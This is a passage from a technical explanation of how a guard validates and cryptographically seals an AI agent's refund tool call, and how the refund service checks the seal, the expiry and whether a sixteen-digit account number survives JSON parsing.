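It looks up the account's owner and confirms that the amount is below 500, has at most two decimal places and is in the currency of the original payment. All the checks pass. The guard then writes a new message in canonical form, with the names in alphabetical order:

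```json
{"arguments":{"account_number":"9314067825501847","amount":42.5,"currency":"USD"},"call_id":"call_81","expires":"2026-11-20T10:05:00Z","name":"issue_refund"}
```

It computes a seal from these exact bytes and sends both to the refund service. The service handles them in this order:

1. It computes the seal again from the bytes it received and refuses the call if the two seals differ.
2. It checks that the message has not expired and that it has not already accepted `call_81`.
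3. It parses the message and runs the refund with the three values, without adding defaults or converting types.
4. It records the values and returns a sealed result for `call_81`.

The guard's guarantee now depends on whether the service recovers the same values from this form. The shop can answer that separately for each field:

| Field | Values the guard can send | Evidence that the service recovers them |
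|---|---|---|
| Account number | Any string of sixteen digits | A JSON parser has no reason to round or reformat digits inside a string |
| Amount | 49,999 amounts from 0.01 to 499.99 | A script can try every amount |
| Currency | The currencies the shop accepts | A script can try every currency |

The argument about account numbers would fail if the service's decoder turned the string into a number, so the shop has to confirm that it does not. Reviewing the decoder's code and testing it with numbers above 2⁵³ would provide good evidence.

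Most faults on this path now lead to a refusal. If the model writes the account number without quotation marks, the guard rejects the call and the agent can ask for a corrected one. If a proxy rewrites `42.5` as `42.50`, the seal no longer matches, even though the amount is the same. The service then refuses the refund, and the shop has to stop the proxy from rewriting messages.

The refund service also has to keep the account number as a string in the request it then sends to the payment service. If the payment service accepts only a JSON number, the shop needs to find out how that service parses sixteen digits before it can claim that the money goes to the account the guard checked.
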